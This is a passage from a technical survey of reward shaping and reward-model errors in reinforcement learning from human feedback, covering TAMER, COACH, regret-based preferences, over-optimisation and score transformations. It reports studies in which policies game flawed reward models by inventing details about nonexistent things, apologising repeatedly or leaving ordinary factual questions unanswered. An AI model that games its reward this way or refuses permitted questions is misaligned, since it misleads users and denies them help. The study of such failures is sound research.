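Knox and Stone then returned the agent to the start when it reached the goal, without ending the task from the agent's point of view. Reaching the goal no longer cut off the praise, and a constant surplus of praise does no harm in an endless task with γ below 1. Agents now performed similarly at every γ below 1, but looking further ahead helped in unfamiliar situations. Of the 19 agents successfully trained at γ = 0.99, 18 found the goal from all ten test states off the usual route, and 9 found a way round a new obstacle. Only one of 14 got round the obstacle at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values.

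This remedy depended on a planner that recomputed the value of every state about 40 times per step, which is feasible for 30 states. With a planner that mostly updated states near the agent, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that praise raised the values of states the agent had already visited while distant ones stayed at their starting value of zero, so the agent kept returning to the visited states, as a Q-learning agent does when its starting values are too low.

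### Praise as a message

Loops also have causes other than too much praise. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked whether people design their feedback for a learner that maximises it or one that interprets it. In their first experiment, 39 participants taught virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Each participant saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each move on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats.

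Of the 39 participants, 36 produced at least one circuit that would attract a reward-maximising dog. Ho and colleagues counted a circuit through the garden only if the participant had separately said that a dog would prefer its mixture of reward and punishment to nothing. With responses coded from −1 to 1, a six-step lap along part of the path and back through the garden earned a total of 1.20 on average. General leniency doesn't explain this, because the average response over all moves was almost exactly zero (−0.03). People rewarded correct steps but didn't deduct enough when the dog moved back to where it could repeat them, a deduction that potential-based shaping makes automatically.

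The participants also differed in what they rewarded. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path and punished any step into the garden, so they rewarded dogs even for walking along the path in the wrong direction. That feedback is a problem for TAMER too, because it barely distinguishes going forward from going back.

Participants who saw only single moves by different dogs could not notice a dog going in circles and correct it. Ho and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with a dog that improved over time and with algorithms that learned from the participants' feedback. Participants again showed a strong bias towards communication. Limiting the scale to physical rewards and punishments, or to spoken ones, also made little difference. Attractive circuits were produced by 36 of 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of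 40 with the spoken one.

If feedback is a message about which action is right, a learner can treat it as evidence. Griffith and colleagues proposed this in 2013 under the name policy shaping. Suppose each label is correct with probability $C$, and let Δ be the number of times the trainer has praised an action minus the number of times the trainer has criticised it. If the action is as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

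$$P(a \text{ is right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$, an action that has received one more praise than criticism gets a probability of 80%, and one that has received two more gets 94%. The learner multiplies these probabilities by those of the policy it has learned from the base reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If that policy chooses left 60% of the time and right 40%, and the trainer has criticised left once and praised right once, the combined policy chooses right 73% of the time.

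Labels aren't added to the return, so the learner can't accumulate praise by repeating a loop. However, the method has no guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. Its formula assumes that labels are independent, but a trainer who misunderstands the task will repeat the same mistake. After ten net praises for a wrong action, the formula gives a chance of about one in a million that the action is wrong.

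A trainer's silence can also be evidence of whether an action was right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) interpret feedback as a discrete message whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy. If a trainer praises 30% of right actions, criticises 80% of wrong ones and otherwise does nothing, silence follows 70% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones. Silence is then 3.5 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, but TAMER would learn nothing from it.

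### Judging against the learner's habits

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that the meaning of feedback doesn't depend on how the learner currently behaves. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they hadn't tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), using another virtual dog. "Bad" dogs walked straight through a forbidden area, "alright" dogs avoided it by a long detour, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. Participants watched their dog behave in one of these ways for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the long detour, and the researchers compared the feedback each type of dog received for its first step.

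| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step (−50 to 50) | Sign of the exact advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | Negative |

The feedback clearly depended on the dog's history. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage models this feedback well, since it also compares an action with the learner's current behaviour. If three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3, the middle one has an advantage of about 1 while the learner nearly always takes the worst, and about −1 once it nearly always takes the best. Under this model, praise for an action also fades as the action becomes a habit, which would explain why trainers give less feedback over time, although boredom would explain it too.

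Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), puts the trainer's feedback $f_t$ directly into a policy-gradient update:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

In COACH, the trainer's feedback replaces the critic. The algorithm converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals $Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$ on average, where $v$ can be any function of the state alone. The trainer can therefore be strict or generous, as long as they are equally so for every action in a given state.

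COACH can also apply feedback to earlier actions, giving older actions less weight. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that this is safe when the feedback equals the current advantage. The advantages of later actions average zero under the policy, so on average they don't change the credit given to earlier actions.

Feedback from people is coarse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the trainer can give only −1, 0 or 1, which mainly sets the direction of the update. This can move a neural network's parameters the wrong way, because one parameter affects many states. If changing a parameter gains 0.1 in each of two states and loses 5 in a third, two of the three signals support the change, even though it causes a net loss of 4.8.

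MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only three with TAMER, which failed at the two that combined simpler behaviours. They traced part of the difference to TAMER's predictions of reward. After many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, one more reward made the robot drive off, because it was smaller than TAMER had predicted and pulled the prediction for staying still below the one for moving forward. In COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, so the results are weak evidence of how either method would do with an ordinary user.

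### When an advantage is a shaped reward

Let $R$ be the base reward that the trainer has in mind. By definition, the advantage under a fixed policy π is

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big], \qquad \Phi = V^\pi.$$

On average, then, exact advantage feedback equals the base reward plus a potential-based shaping term. It also meets the condition for episodes that end, because $V^\pi$ is zero in terminal states. A learner that maximises the discounted sum of this feedback, with the same γ, arrives at a policy that is optimal under $R$, even if π was poor. A learner that only takes the action with the highest advantage in each state will do at least as well as π, but it may need new feedback on its improved policy to improve further.

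All of this requires a single policy π. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a learner at A can stay there or move to B, and at B can return to A or move to a goal with a reward of 10. At first the learner stays at A and returns there whenever it is placed at B. It then learns to move from B to the goal, and finally to move from A to B.

| Move | Advantage at first | After it learns to leave B for the goal | After it also learns to leave A |
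|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| A → B | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B → A | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |
| B → goal | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each column on its own is a safe reward. But a trainer would probably teach the last step first, and so judge the two moves from B under the first policy (0 for going back, 10 for the goal), then judge the move from A to B under the second policy, at 9. Each judgement is exact when it is made. If they are combined into one reward, the direct route is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 and circling between A and B is worth 9/0.19 ≈ 47. The learner gains B's potential under the second policy when it enters B but doesn't lose it when it goes back, because the move back was judged when B's potential was zero. This breaks the pairing condition for dynamic potentials.

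Pooling is harmless if the trainer judges every move equally often under every version of the policy. The pooled feedback is then the average of the three columns, which is potential-based shaping with the average of the three value functions as Φ. Live training won't be this balanced, because a learner visits different states as it improves and trainers concentrate on whatever needs correcting. COACH avoids the problem by using each judgement once, soon after the trainer makes it. TAMER pools judgements but compares only the actions within a state, and in this example it would still choose correctly, moving from A to B and from B to the goal.

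In the virtual-dog experiment, people's feedback only partly matched the advantage. The sign was right for bad and good dogs, but an alright dog that repeated its usual detour received −18.3 when it should have received zero. Feedback for alright and good dogs did not differ significantly. Participants may have compared the detour partly with the best route, which they had seen, and only partly with the dog's habits. COACH could tolerate that stricter standard if people applied it equally to all actions, but the experiment compared feedback on only one move, so we can't tell whether they did.

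Two of the earlier results also suggest that people's feedback is not exactly the advantage. Under a fixed policy, the advantages of the learner's own actions average zero in every state, but Knox and Stone's trainers gave more praise than criticism. Trainers who judged an improving learner against its past behaviour would also give it more praise than criticism, but that hardly explains the praise for Tetris agents that stayed bad. With γ = 1, the values cancel over a lap, so the advantages add up to the base reward collected on it. If the feedback were exactly the advantage, a total of 1.20 for a lap through the garden would mean that the teachers wanted the dog to walk there. They more likely judged each move by its own standard.

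In RLHF, judges compare two complete responses to the same prompt, which removes part of this difficulty. A standard applied equally to both responses cancels out, and a finished response has no later actions whose value could change with the policy.

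## When the base reward is itself learned

Potential-based shaping preserves the policies that are best under the base reward, whether or not that reward is good. In RLHF, the base reward is a model's prediction of people's judgements, so shaping also preserves the effects of any errors in that prediction.

### The best policy under a flawed score

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. A careful judge would value them at 5, 4 and 1, but the reward model scores them at 5, 4 and 7. C might be a confident answer full of invented references. A designer adds potential-based shaping, with a potential of 3 at the prompt and 0 at the end of each response.

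| Response | True value | Learned score | Total after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 4 |

C scores 2 points higher than A both before and after shaping. A potential that predicts the learned score well rewards the opening tokens of C, so the learner reaches C sooner if shaping works as intended.

Even a designer who knew the true values could not prevent this with a potential. If the potential fell from 3 at the prompt to 1 halfway through C, the learner would lose 2 on the first half and gain 7 − 1 = 6 on the second, for the same total of 4. The learner might take longer to settle on C, but C would still be best. To make A best, the designer has to take more than 2 off C's total, which requires breaking the invariance.

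A KL penalty reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If the reference model considers the three responses equally likely and β = 1, the optimal policy produces C 84% of the time. The average learned score rises from 5.3 to 6.6, while the average true value falls from 3.3 to 1.6.

### How much an error can cost

If the reward model's error has a known limit, so does the loss. Suppose the learned score $\hat r$ is within ε of the true value $r$ for every possible response. Every policy's expected learned score $\hat J$ is then within ε of its expected true value $J$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true values and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned scores. Then

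$$J(\pi^*) \le \hat J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon \le \hat J(\hat\pi) + \varepsilon \le J(\hat\pi) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher learned score than $\hat\pi$. Optimising the learned score instead of the true one therefore loses at most 2ε. The loss can reach this bound. If two responses are worth 6 and 4 and the model scores both at 5, then ε = 1, and a learner that picks the worse response loses 2.

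The same proof works with a KL penalty, because the penalty lowers both objectives by the same amount for any given policy. If training stops when the policy is still δ short of the best learned score, the total loss is at most 2ε + δ. Shaping can reduce δ by speeding up training, but it has no effect on ε.

An error that is equal for all responses to a prompt doesn't change their ranking, so a designer can subtract any constant from the errors for that prompt before measuring ε. In the example the errors are 0, 0 and 6. Subtracting 3 leaves −3, −3 and 3, so ε is 3 and the bound on the loss is 6. The actual loss from choosing C over A is 4. The bound is much weaker for a model that scores individual tokens, because the errors add up. With an error of up to ε per token and no discounting, the score of a 300-token response can be wrong by 300ε, so the loss can reach 600ε.

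Developers can rarely use this bound, because it needs a limit on the error for every response the policy might write. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of only ten tokens. Developers usually have accuracy on a sample of comparisons, which is weak evidence about rare responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that an average is a poor substitute because optimisation can concentrate on the responses whose scores are much too high.

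For example, suppose responses like C make up one in 10,000 of the reference model's outputs, and the reward model correctly scores all other outputs 5. The average error is then 0.0006, and a test set of 1,000 comparisons would probably contain no such response. With the same reward model, and so the same accuracy, the optimal policy produces these responses a negligible 0.07% of the time when β = 1, but 69% of the time when β = 0.2 and almost 100% when β = 0.1.

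In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) show that reward models with the same accuracy can reward opposite faults, which policies then learn. They trained two small reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, until both agreed with held-out preferences 79.8% of the time. They then trained policies against each and asked them about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things. Policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the Llama-based model did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

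### What comparisons leave open

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two token-level rewards predict the same preference probabilities for every pair of responses to a prompt, their totals can differ only by a constant for that prompt. With γ = 1, such rewards differ by potential-based shaping, so they have the same optimal policy, with or without a KL penalty. Even with unlimited data, comparisons of whole responses therefore identify a token-level reward only up to this shaping. They don't determine the constant for each prompt or how a response's total is divided among its tokens.

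Members of the family can differ widely. A two-token response with a total of 1 could have token rewards of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 5 and −4. A network's architecture, starting parameters and course of training determine which of these it learns, so a high reward on one token is not evidence that judges liked that token. The choice can affect learning speed for the same reasons as any other potential.

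Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, such ambiguity matters unless every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Comparisons of whole responses are therefore enough for finding the best policy, but not for discarding all answers that score below 3, because the zero point is arbitrary, or for finding the token where an answer went wrong.

The Bradley–Terry model infers the distances between scores from how often judges choose the lower-valued response. If judges always chose the more valuable response, their choices would reveal only the order of the responses, and values of 5, 4 and 1 would fit as well as 5, 4.9 and −100. The best policy under a KL penalty would differ between these two sets of values, even though the best response is the same.

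Comparisons of segments can reveal more. A segment is a stretch of behaviour that can begin and end partway through a task, like the short clips that Christiano and colleagues showed people in 2017. With γ = 1, shaping changes a segment's total reward by the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. Suppose two half-written answers to the same prompt have each earned a reward of 1 and have potentials of 2 and 0. The unshaped reward predicts that judges will choose the first answer 50% of the time, while the shaped reward predicts 88%. Enough judgements would show which prediction is right. Segments that share both their start and their end reveal nothing about the potential, and neither do complete responses to one prompt, since the potential is zero at the end of each.

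All this assumes that judges add up the reward inside the segment and ignore what comes before and after it.

### Preferences based on regret

People may not judge segments by their total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, consider a task with a reward of −1 per step until the learner reaches a goal. Two segments begin in the same place and each last two steps, but one moves towards the goal and the other away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so a judge who only added up rewards would have no preference, but most people would choose the one that moves towards the goal.

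Knox and colleagues assume instead that people compare regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. With no randomness and no discounting, the regret of a segment is

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

The segment that moves towards the goal has a regret of 0, and the other has a regret of 4, two for the steps it wasted and two for the steps needed to undo them. The model predicts that a judge will choose the better segment 98% of the time. In 2022, Knox and colleagues found that this model fitted a set of human preferences better than one based on summed rewards.

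The regret of a segment is the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. The usual training procedure fits a function whose sum over a segment predicts preferences, and treats that function as a reward. If people judge by regret, the learned function approximates $A^*$. Shaping the true reward changes the segment's total reward and the values at its two ends by amounts that cancel, so regret-based comparisons contain no information about the potential.

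Using the exact $A^*$ as a reward is safe, because it equals the true reward shaped with the ideal potential, $V^*$. The best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, so the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. Knox and colleagues call this reward highly shaped and suggest it may explain why RLHF works well despite assuming that people add up rewards.

The experiments that tested this used small, randomly generated grid worlds and preferences generated from the regret model itself. Q-learners trained on 100 grids improved faster when their reward was a function fitted to 100,000 noiseless preferences than when it was the true reward. Taking the action with the highest fitted value worked better still and needed no reinforcement learning. The speed-up in training therefore came from information in the preferences, and a full comparison would include the effort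 of collecting 100,000 of them. The experiments do not test whether people judge by regret, because the preferences came from a program designed to judge that way.

Unlike the exact function, a learned approximation of $A^*$ can be off by an arbitrary constant. If all segments in the data have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no predicted preference. Suppose waiting has an optimal advantage of −1 and moving towards the goal has 0. Adding 1.5 to both makes waiting worth 0.5 per step, so an undiscounted learner can collect unlimited reward by never finishing. A large enough negative constant makes the learner end the task as soon as it can, even if it should keep going.

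As a remedy, Knox and colleagues let segments continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, which gives the other rewards a fixed point of comparison. In 30 grids with three-step segments, this greatly improved learners that used the fitted function as a reward. (The caption to that result attributes the improvement to learners that take the highest-valued action directly, which contradicts the paper's text and the theory, since a constant cannot change which action has the highest value.) The remedy moved the highest reward in each state towards 0, but not all the way. Across 1,080 runs, the sign of the highest total reward available from any loop strongly predicted whether the remaining error helped or hurt.

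The two accounts of preference agree for single answers to a prompt. Both responses start from the same prompt and end the task, so the one with the higher total reward also has the lower regret. The accounts differ for conversations with several turns. Developers usually train a model to maximise the score of its next reply, as if later turns did not matter, and Knox and colleagues point out that the summed-reward account does not justify this. If judges compare replies by regret, the score already reflects a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so maximising it one reply at a time is correct. But comparing by regret requires judges to foresee how the conversation will go.

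### Rising scores without rising quality

In the standard experiment on reward-model errors, published in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the proxies. This let them measure quality throughout training without collecting new human judgements. The proxy score kept rising, but past some point the gold score fell. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the gap between the two scores grew along predictable curves as optimisation became stronger. Later researchers found similar declines with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains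 a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

In the 2022 experiments, more training data and larger proxies both reduced the problem, while the size of the policy did not change the shape of the curve. The experiments measure how well a proxy stands in for the gold model, which is itself only a better model. They are a reasonable test of the mechanism, but quality may start to fall at a different point when humans judge it.

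More recent results are milder. Wang and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps and measured quality with the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. They put all the scores on a common scale and calculated

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}},$$

which is the share of the apparent improvement that the gold models did not confirm. Depending on the combination of policy and proxy, it came to between 41% and 66%. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell. In one run that they followed closely, it peaked at step 370, and the unconfirmed share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

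They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can drift. An exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty showed a larger but still small fall in the gold score, of 0.067 standard deviations. Shaping would not have directly raised the plateau. If it had halved the number of steps without changing the policy's path, the gold score would have peaked at about step 185, and developers who trained for the full 600 steps would have gained nothing from shaping.

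### Retraining while the policy learns

An obvious way to correct a flawed reward model is to collect judgements on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them. In the opening example, people would see C and mark it down, and the scores might change from 5, 4 and 7 to 5, 4 and 2. The highest-scoring response would then be A instead of C, as the developers intended.

No invariance theorem covers a base reward that changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem allows the potential to change but requires the base reward to stay fixed. Bahrpeyma classifies RLHF with an updated reward model as reward replacement and records no guarantee that it preserves the best policy. He also notes that updating the reward model creates a feedback loop, in which the policy's outputs determine the data for the next reward model, which then determines how the policy changes.

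For whole responses under a KL penalty, retraining leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r_{\text{old}}(x,y) + c(x)$$

for every response $y$ that the reference model could produce. The new version may score all answers to one prompt higher, and all answers to another lower, but it must keep the differences within each prompt. For token-level rewards, the change must be a difference of potentials that is zero at the end of every response. Without a KL penalty, it is enough for the highest-scoring responses to stay the same. If the change isn't exactly constant but every response's score moves by no more than η once the constant is removed, the bound from earlier applies again: a policy that was best under the old version is within 2η of the best under the new one.

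Even a constant change can do harm if a program mixes scores from two versions of the reward model. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and retraining adds 3 to every score. If a GRPO program scores the first two with the old version and the others with the new one, it compares 2 and 1 with 3.5 and 3.5. The two worst responses then have advantages of 1 each, and the best has −0.5. In PPO, a critic that learned from the old scores will at first underestimate the new ones by 3. With full returns, this error only makes the updates noisier, because it doesn't depend on the response.

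If the designer uses the reward model's ratings of unfinished text as the potential, retraining the model can also change the potential. The pairing rule for dynamic potentials makes this change safe, but it does not address the change in the final scores.

### Results with retrained reward models

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how much retraining the reward model helps. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models only 70 million, so the reward models could easily make errors.

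In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. For comparison, choosing the best of 256 samples produces a KL divergence of at most about 4.5. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at a divergence of about 200. The gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained.

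Training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best, but it also used the most data, so the result doesn't show that old preferences are valuable in themselves. Models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than the first round's model, which was also trained on 1,000, so collecting judgements on the policy's current outputs helped regardless of the amount of data.

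The most reliable method started each round from the fine-tuned model instead of the policy trained in the previous round. Policies carried over from the previous round did not recover once they had over-optimised, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long training, which left the policies with too little randomness to find better answers. Correcting the reward therefore did not undo the effects of the faulty one, even though the optimal policy depends only on the current reward. Reaching a flawed optimum quickly could be a disadvantage for a developer who plans to correct the reward later and continue from the same policy.

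*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrains the reward model at every step instead of in rounds, using mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Of the answers the checker accepted, 96% were correct, but it recognised only 63% of all correct answers because it could not read unusual formats. At each step, another language model turns a response the checker accepted into a wrong one, and the method trains the reward model to score the original higher. The reward model can then recognise correct answers that the checker would miss. The paper reports a gain of 0.54% in average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but ordinary variation between training runs could account for much of a gain that small.

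*Cooper* depends on a source of truth outside the reward model, but *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method without one. The reward model scores a group of the policy's responses, discards the ambiguous ones, labels the rest good or bad, and trains on those labels. This can sharpen judgements that are already mostly right, but it could also entrench mistakes. If responses A, B and C score 5, 4 and 7 but C is actually the worst, C would be labelled good because it is above the average of 5.3, and A and B would be labelled bad, unless the filter removed them. The next version of the reward model would favour C even more.

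*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) takes a third approach, giving the reward model access to the policy's internal states so that its scores can adapt as the policy changes. In the paper's example of the problem, a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy kept apologising until training collapsed. Access to the policy's internal states might help a reward model detect such a pattern, but it would still need evidence that the apologies are unwanted.

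Developers can partly predict what a new reward model will do before they train against it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sample responses from the current policy and score them with both versions. For a feature $f$ of a response, such as its length or its number of headings, they predict a change of

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_x(f,\; r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big],$$

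where the covariance is taken across responses to the same prompt and κ reflects how far training has gone. If two of four responses contain 10 list items each, the others contain none, and the new version adds 0.5 to the score of those with lists, the covariance is 1.25. If it also adds 3 to all four, the covariance is still 1.25. A change that is constant within each prompt has a covariance of zero with everything, which agrees with the condition for harmless retraining.

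Wang and colleagues tested the formula on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They made eight edited reward models that scored headings, lists, summaries and resource lists differently, plus an unedited control, and trained against each from six starting policies. They fixed their predictions beforehand. They set aside two edits that made responses grow uncontrollably. For the rest, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent across starting policies, and explained 82% of the variation in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. The fitted values of κ were between 41 and 49, whereas the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives 200, so these policies were still far from the optimum that invariance theorems describe.

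They also replaced the original reward model, which had learned from 3,000 comparisons, with three better ones trained on 20,000 or 80,000. The gold score rose early in training under all three, and their ranking after 30 steps still held after 200. With the edited models, the forecast almost perfectly ranked the edits by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold scores over steps 20 to 30. By steps 160 to 200 that ranking had largely reversed, so a developer who chose between the edits based on a 30-step trial would probably have picked one of the worst.

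## Rescaling and capping the reward model's score

Developers can transform a flawed reward model's score before the policy trains on it, for example by capping it, instead of retraining the model. RLHF researchers often call this reward shaping too. Yang and colleagues define shaping broadly enough to include it, as any change to the base reward that speeds up or steers learning "without substantially altering the optimal policy". But the 1999 theorem covers only added rewards built from a potential, and most transformations of the score change the optimal policy.

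### What a transformation does to the optimum

If a whole response is treated as a single action, there are no intermediate states. The potential must be zero at the end, so potential-based shaping can only add the same constant, $-\Phi(x)$, to the score of every response to a prompt $x$. Centring, which subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt, is a shift of this kind and leaves the differences between those scores unchanged.

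The sigmoid function σ maps every score into the range from 0 to 1 and changes the gaps between scores. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e$ to the power of the gap between their scores. For scores of 4 and 2, the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.982 and 0.881, and the factor falls to $e^{0.101} \approx 1.1$. The first response still has the higher score, but the optimal policy favours it only slightly more than the reference model does.

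A weaker penalty cannot undo this. Setting β = 0.05 brings the factor for this pair back up to about 7.6, but it also raises the factor for scores of 0 and −2 to about 2,000. Both factors were 7.4 on the raw scores with β = 1.

Without a KL penalty, any increasing transformation of the score leaves the best response to each prompt unchanged. It can still change which policy is best among those a network can represent, because the same network must answer every prompt. Suppose one policy scores 4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 1.9 on all of them. The first has the higher average score, 2 against 1.9. Applying the sigmoid to each score changes the averages to 0.74 and 0.87, so the second policy is better.

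An increasing transformation also cannot lower the rank of a response that the reward model ranks too high. In the earlier example, the reward model gave responses A, B and C scores of 5, 4 and 7, although C was the worst. C keeps the highest score after any such transformation. With β = 1, subtracting 4 from the scores and applying the sigmoid still reduces C's share of the optimal policy's output from 84% to 41%. But keeping the original scores and raising β to 5 reduces it to 45%, so a fair test of a transformation should also compare it with a stronger KL penalty.

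### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transformation from a definition of a good response. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. If the aim is to sample from the reference model's good responses, each response's probability should be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times its probability of being good. With β = 1, the optimal policy has this form if the score used in training is the log of that probability:

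$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

If two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores raises the probability of the second relative to the first by a factor of 10. With transformed scores, the factor is only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so most of the tenfold increase would reflect noise. Below the reference, the transformation is close to linear, so training keeps most of the incentive to improve weak responses. A response 2 points below the reference gains on one 4 points below by a factor of 6.6, compared with 7.4 for raw scores.

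They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using a reward model with 220 million parameters and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses to each prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal. After 20,000 steps of PPO, policies trained on the transformed score beat those trained on the raw score at every KL distance from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. Comparing at equal distances matters because compressing the scores makes a policy move less for the same β. The transformed score also led to fewer shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

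The larger reward model learned from the same preferences as the small one and may share its errors, so it is useful that the prompted judge agrees. Training had converged in all cases, so the experiments show a better end point but don't show whether training was faster.

Centring alone made no difference, as the theory predicts when the same constant is subtracted from the score of every response to a prompt. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw score. Because the zero point can vary between prompts, a fixed threshold may be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others.

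The transformation also helps when developers combine two reward models. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, the sum of the transformed scores is the log of the probability that a response is good in both respects. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good in each respect, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the first response has the higher transformed sum because it is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects.

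### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples $M$ responses from the reference model and trains the policy on

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^m\big).$$

The rescaled score is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response would beat a reference response, so it lies between 0 and 1. The bound is meant to address two problems. In experiments, quality tended to fall once the raw score passed a threshold, which was about 6 in one set of runs. Large rewards also make it harder for PPO's critic to learn accurate values, which makes the updates erratic.

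The curve is steepest where a response scores the same as the reference, which is roughly where training starts, and flattens as the policy improves. Fu and colleagues also tried a bounded curve that rose slowly at first and quickly later. Training with it gave a lower win rate early on and led to over-optimisation later.

They trained two models, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, with PPO on two dialogue datasets of about 33,000 and 43,000 examples. The reward models matched about 70% of held-out preferences. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from. The table gives the results for Gemma2-2B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, with win rates adjusted for length.

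| Method | What it does | Win rate after one epoch | Win rate of best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Nothing | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | Separates length from quality in the reward model | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Regularisation | Penalises large scores when training the reward model | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Standardising | Subtracts the running mean and divides by the spread | 0.0% | 69.9% |
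| Clipping | Keeps scores within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Min–max | Rescales by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | Applies the transformation of Wang and colleagues | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | Applies a sigmoid to the centred score | 70.8% | 69.4% |

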